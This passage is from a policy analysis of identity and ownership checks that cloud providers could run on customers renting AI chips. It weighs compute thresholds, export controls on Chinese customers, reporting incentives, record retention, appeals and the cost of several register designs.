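It would need the following times to reach the thresholds in other rules and proposals:

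| Threshold | Where it comes from | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | 1.1 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York laws | 10.6 years |

Training in 8-bit would halve these times at the same utilization, but nobody spends five years training one model. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) calculated that completing 10^26 operations in 60 days takes at least 48,000 H100s. That is about 760 million TPP, or 63 times the export limit.

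The difference affects how many companies a rule can cover. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 670,000 H100s abroad, by the estimate cited earlier. That is enough for at most 883 companies with 758 chips each, or 13 with 48,000 each. The real numbers are probably smaller, because a few large companies rent much of the total. But if an agency received a report on every customer above the export limit, most of the reports would be about companies far too small to train a frontier model.

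Using 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for export control would be the opposite mistake. A Chinese company could then rent 5,000 H100s for 19 months before anyone had to check who owned it. A company that only ran a chatbot on 5,000 H100s would also reach 10^26 after 19 months and appear on a list of frontier developers. An early-notice rule could avoid this by covering only customers whose contracts let them perform 10^26 operations within a year, which takes about 8,000 H100s. It would still include some large chatbot companies but leave out smaller ones that take more than a year to reach the total.

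Because some customers buy more chips later, Egan and Heim would have providers set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off a customer that reaches it without completing the identity check. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than a frontier developer or far more than the threshold. But they estimate that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as the final training run. A provider that counts all the computing on an account could therefore report a developer whose training run has reached only a quarter of the threshold.

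The export limit burdens providers less than its low level suggests. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that a customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. If that is still true, providers' sales staff have already spoken to most of the customers the export rule covers.

### Whether to bar Chinese customers or watch them

Once a provider has found that a customer has a Chinese parent, the government can bar the customer or let it continue under supervision. Heim and Egan argued for supervision, because a provider can cut off access to a rented chip but nobody can recall an exported one. They recommended barring only companies of particular concern, such as those on the Entity List. BIS could intervene if a Chinese company ordered a record amount of computing.

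They feared that a general ban would push Chinese developers to build up their own industry or rent from providers in countries with weaker rules. American providers would lose customers, and the government would lose information and influence. They also thought the United States could safely wait, because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first and, at the time, had to report safety test results to the government. Officials would then learn about a dangerous ability early enough to tighten the rules.

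BIS now takes the opposite view, arguing that companies can use rented computing to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These companies already need a licence to buy the chips, so BIS calls limiting their rental a logical extension of existing controls.

Supervision has serious weaknesses. A provider can stop a customer's next training run but cannot take back a model the customer has already trained. It can see how large a run is, but not whether the model is for a bank or an army. Heim and Egan themselves warned that Chinese companies might send many small jobs abroad to free their chips at home for training. Each job could look harmless to the provider.

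The case for waiting is also weaker than it was in 2023. Heim and Egan wrote that year that models had not yet shown national security risks that justified strong restrictions, and that the government should expand its limits if such risks became significant. In June 2026 the Commerce Department considered two American models dangerous enough to restrict temporarily. Heim and Egan had relied on mandatory reporting of safety tests for early warning, but that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order that imposed it.

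But the government also loses information when it bars customers. A Chinese developer may respond by splitting its order among ten operators, as in the earlier example. Officials would learn more if it openly rented the same 7,000 chips from one supervised provider. Heim and Egan proposed that the Commerce Department collect figures from providers every six months on how much computing they have contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small orders might reveal such splitting. Providers would have to sort customers by parent company, however, or an order from a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary would count as Singaporean.

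The Bureau of Industry and Security can combine the two approaches by granting a licence on condition that the provider reports the number of chips and any large training job. A rule it issued in January 2026 already sets similar conditions for some chip exports. The recipient must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including users whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

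A supervised licence would make sense for a Chinese company that runs a shopping assistant, but little sense for a developer that works for the Chinese military, because supervision would not stop the military from benefiting. The hard cases are large commercial developers whose models could have both civilian and military uses. Supervising them is useful only if BIS is willing to end a profitable contract before a training run finishes.

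### Honest reports and punishment

A regulator that wants early notice has to rely partly on what customers say they plan to do. Export controls and licensing requirements give customers a reason to lie. If a provider demands a licence from anyone who declares a training run, an unlicensed developer will say it is renting the chips to run a finished model.

Providers may have a reason to keep quiet too. Suppose a provider discovers that a customer it has served for a year has a Chinese parent, and that it should have had a licence. The fine is $30 million, and BIS has a 10 percent chance of finding out on its own. Silence then costs the provider $3 million on average. If BIS halves the fine for companies that confess, confession still costs $15 million. For confession to be cheaper, the provider needs:

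**reduction in the fine > 1 − chance of discovery**

If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, BIS would have to forgive more than 90 percent of the fine. If inspections raised the chance to 60 percent, halving the fine would be enough. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and the loss of future chip supplies, either of which could matter more to an operator than a fine.

American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until regulators imposed a large fine in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore want substantial penalties for deliberate violations and help for companies trying to comply. The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers included civil or criminal penalties, depending on the offence, according to Cassidy Levy Kent.

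BIS has tried to encourage companies to be honest under its chip controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that in May 2026 the agency directed companies to its procedure for disclosing their own violations. It also allowed genuine data center operators that were otherwise following the rules to keep using advanced chips they already had until further notice, which gives operators that expect to keep their chips less reason to hide them.

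Another solution is to have one agency collect reports and another punish violations. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which cannot suspend their licences. A pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a suspension. An agency that keeps a register of training runs could promise not to punish late or mistaken reports. It could hardly promise to hide a Chinese military project from BIS, so the protection would have to cover errors in reporting but not any violation the reports reveal.

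### How long to keep the records

Investigators want providers to keep login and address records for a long time, because they may discover an attack late and then have to follow it through several providers. If each provider takes 21 days to answer, as in the earlier example, they can get records from:

**1 + (days kept − days to discovery) ÷ 21 providers, rounded down**

If the victim discovers the attack after 30 days, 90 days of logs let investigators reach three providers, and 180 days let them reach eight. But some attacks stay hidden much longer. The first infected SolarWinds updates went undiscovered for about nine months. For an attack like that, 180 days of logs would not go back far enough to help, while a full year would let investigators reach five providers.

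The argument for deleting records early is that nearly all of them concern people who have done nothing wrong, and that whatever a provider keeps can be stolen or put to new uses by officials. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep everyone's communications records for six months to two years. The court objected in part because the directive covered everybody, even people with no connection to serious crime. A rule requiring cloud providers to keep all customers' logs for a year might fail in Europe for the same reason.

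Much of this conflict disappears if different records have different deletion deadlines. A provider can destroy its copy of a passport once it has verified the customer, and keep only the name and the result. It can keep records of a frontier developer's chip-hours for years with little risk to privacy, because they describe a company. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals much more than companies. The remaining dispute is over how long to keep ordinary customers' logs, which investigators of cyberattacks need most. A government could keep the standard period short and rely on quick requests to preserve specific logs, but investigators would then be unable to trace some attackers whose victims notice late.

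### Secret reports and the right to an appeal

If a provider suspects a crime, the police usually want it to say nothing to the customer, because a customer who is warned might delete files or move to another provider. When an American bank reports a customer, it is not allowed to tell them. Law enforcement agencies sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open, because closing it would warn the owner.

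By contrast, if a provider stops a developer's training run, the developer needs to know why the provider acted and what evidence it had. Without that information, the developer can't use the process for appeals and corrective action that Heim and colleagues suggest. The provider may have just confused two companies with similar names, for example, but the developer can't point that out if the report is secret.

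A regulator could require that secret reports lead only to an investigation, and that any decision to cut off a developer's computing access rest on evidence the developer may see. Police would then have to choose between continuing to watch a suspect and stopping its work. If they let a 58-day training run continue for 30 days while they gathered evidence, the developer would complete just over half of it. In an emergency, the provider could stop the run at once and the regulator could explain why within days. The regulator might lose some cases in which its only evidence comes from a source it cannot reveal.

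### Records that other countries would trust

Intelligence agencies can use customer records to find out who is behind a suspicious order, which helps export-control officials in particular. But foreign customers and governments will be reluctant to supply records they expect those agencies to read. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft figures from 2022, according to which the US government used foreign-intelligence law to demand access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts. Chinese companies have a similar problem abroad, because a 2017 law requires them to assist Chinese intelligence work.

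Sharing personal data can be difficult even among allies. The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that an American provider could report a customer based in an allied country to that country's government instead of to Washington. The allied government would then pass on some of the information under an agreement. The United States would have less control over the investigation but would probably get more cooperation.

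The same arrangement would not work between the United States and China, since each would suspect the other of changing the records or using them to spy. To verify an agreement, they would need a separate system that reveals as little as possible, such as the neutral data center described earlier. Investigators and export-control officials need real names and detailed logs, which are probably the records a rival state would least want to share.

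### An ownership check for export control only

The narrowest design would make providers establish the ultimate parent of every customer above 12 million TPP. They would repeat the check when a customer's order or ownership changed, and give the records to BIS on request or with a licence application. This is close to what BIS now requires of overseas data centers, but it would also cover data centers in the United States.

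An ownership check is well suited to BIS's goal of stopping companies from getting around its chip restrictions by renting abroad, because it would make it much harder for a large company to rent chips openly through a subsidiary. The check can still fail against a shell company, and a customer can avoid it by renting a little less than the limit from each of several providers.

It would do little for the other purposes. Providers would record how many chips a customer has but not what it does with them, so regulators would get no notice of training runs. An attacker who rents two servers, each with eight H100s, would use about 2 percent of the limit and go unidentified. The records could still help a licensing regulator or an international inspector connect a subsidiary with its parent.

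If 1,000 customers each needed a $20,000 check every year, providers would pay $20 million a year. Each check would add about 0.1 percent to the price of a year's contract at the limit. Lost business could cost far more, judging by the cloud contracts that companies reportedly delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest. That could make the chips easier to count, but the operator would be less free to move idle capacity between customers.

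### A register of very large training runs

In this design, providers would send the agency that tests models a report on every customer, American or foreign, whose contract allows it to perform 10^26 operations within a year. The report would include the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the planned purpose. The provider would add the actual chip-hours at the end.

The agency would hear about a rented training run months before it starts. It could also compare the chip-hours with the amount of computing the developer reports, although chip-hours show only the most a run could have used. If Congress introduced licences, providers would already know which customers to check. The register could become the first draft of a national declaration under an international agreement, but inspectors would still have to verify it.

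The register would miss a Chinese company with 5,000 H100s and almost all hackers. It would also miss developers that use their own data centers, unless they had to report too. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider within the same company have a strong incentive to collude. They suggest direct inspections, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and possibly licences for the operators of large data centers.

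Heim and Egan expected the cost to be manageable because so few customers would be affected. By contrast, they noted, banks and other financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022, largely because those rules cover every customer. If providers filed 60 reports a year and spent $50,000 on each, the register would cost them $3 million a year. If a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $175 million, each report would add 0.03 percent to the price. FinCEN's budget is about $650,000 per employee, so an office of 20 people might cost the government $13 million a year, excluding any model testing.

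### A combined scheme with separate files

A government that wants to serve all six purposes could build a layered scheme. Egan and Heim suggested a version of this in 2023, with a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough one for frontier developers. The 2024 proposal also combined several aims, as the National Law Review noted, but it would have given all the powers to the Commerce Department.

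A safer version would divide the records:

- Providers verify the name of everyone who rents computing power and keep the result themselves. Police need a legal order to see it.
- Above 12 million TPP, providers also record the customer's owners, and BIS may see that file.
- The agency that tests models keeps the register of very large training runs.
- The licensing authority sends providers a list of licensed and suspended developers, but does not receive their customer lists.

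An official who needed information from another agency's file would have to name the customer and give a reason, and an outside reviewer would check these requests. This would slow urgent investigations, so the reviewer might have to approve some requests after the official has seen the information.

Complete separation would also make some violations harder to find. Suppose a developer splits a training run among three providers and uses a different subsidiary at each. Heim and Egan suggest that providers look for shared customers with private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing any others. But the subsidiaries have different names, so the providers would find no match unless they compared parent companies. That comparison would use ownership data collected for export control to find an undeclared training run. The law could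 allow this one comparison for customers above half the training threshold, which would exclude small customers.

The light identity check would account for most of the files. If it covered 2 million accounts at $5 each, and 2 percent of them needed a manual review costing $200, the total would be $18 million in the first year. That is tiny compared with banks' costs, but it assumes that providers check each customer only once. Requiring them to monitor customers for suspicious behaviour, as banks do, would make the scheme cost much more. Some honest customers would also lack the right documents or refuse to hand them over.

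| Purpose | Ownership check | Training register | Combined scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Good above the limit, weak against shell companies | Covers only the largest customers | Like the ownership check, but better at finding split orders |
| Early notice | None | Good for rented runs | Good for rented runs |
| Checking reports | Number of chips only | Upper limit on computing | Upper limit, including subsidiaries |
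| Tracing | Almost none | Almost none | Some help, unless the attacker uses a stolen account |
| Licences and safety duties | Identifies the owner | Shows which customers to check | Good for rented compute |
| International limits | Shows who rents abroad | List of declared runs | Both, but inspectors must still verify them |

A government could get most of these benefits by adopting both the ownership check and the training register, with a narrow rule for comparing them. In the examples here, that would mean keeping files on about 1,000 customers. The other 2 million files in the combined scheme would mainly help trace attackers, many of whom could avoid the identity check by using someone else's account. A legislature should therefore ask for much better evidence that identity checks help solve crimes before it extends them to everyone.
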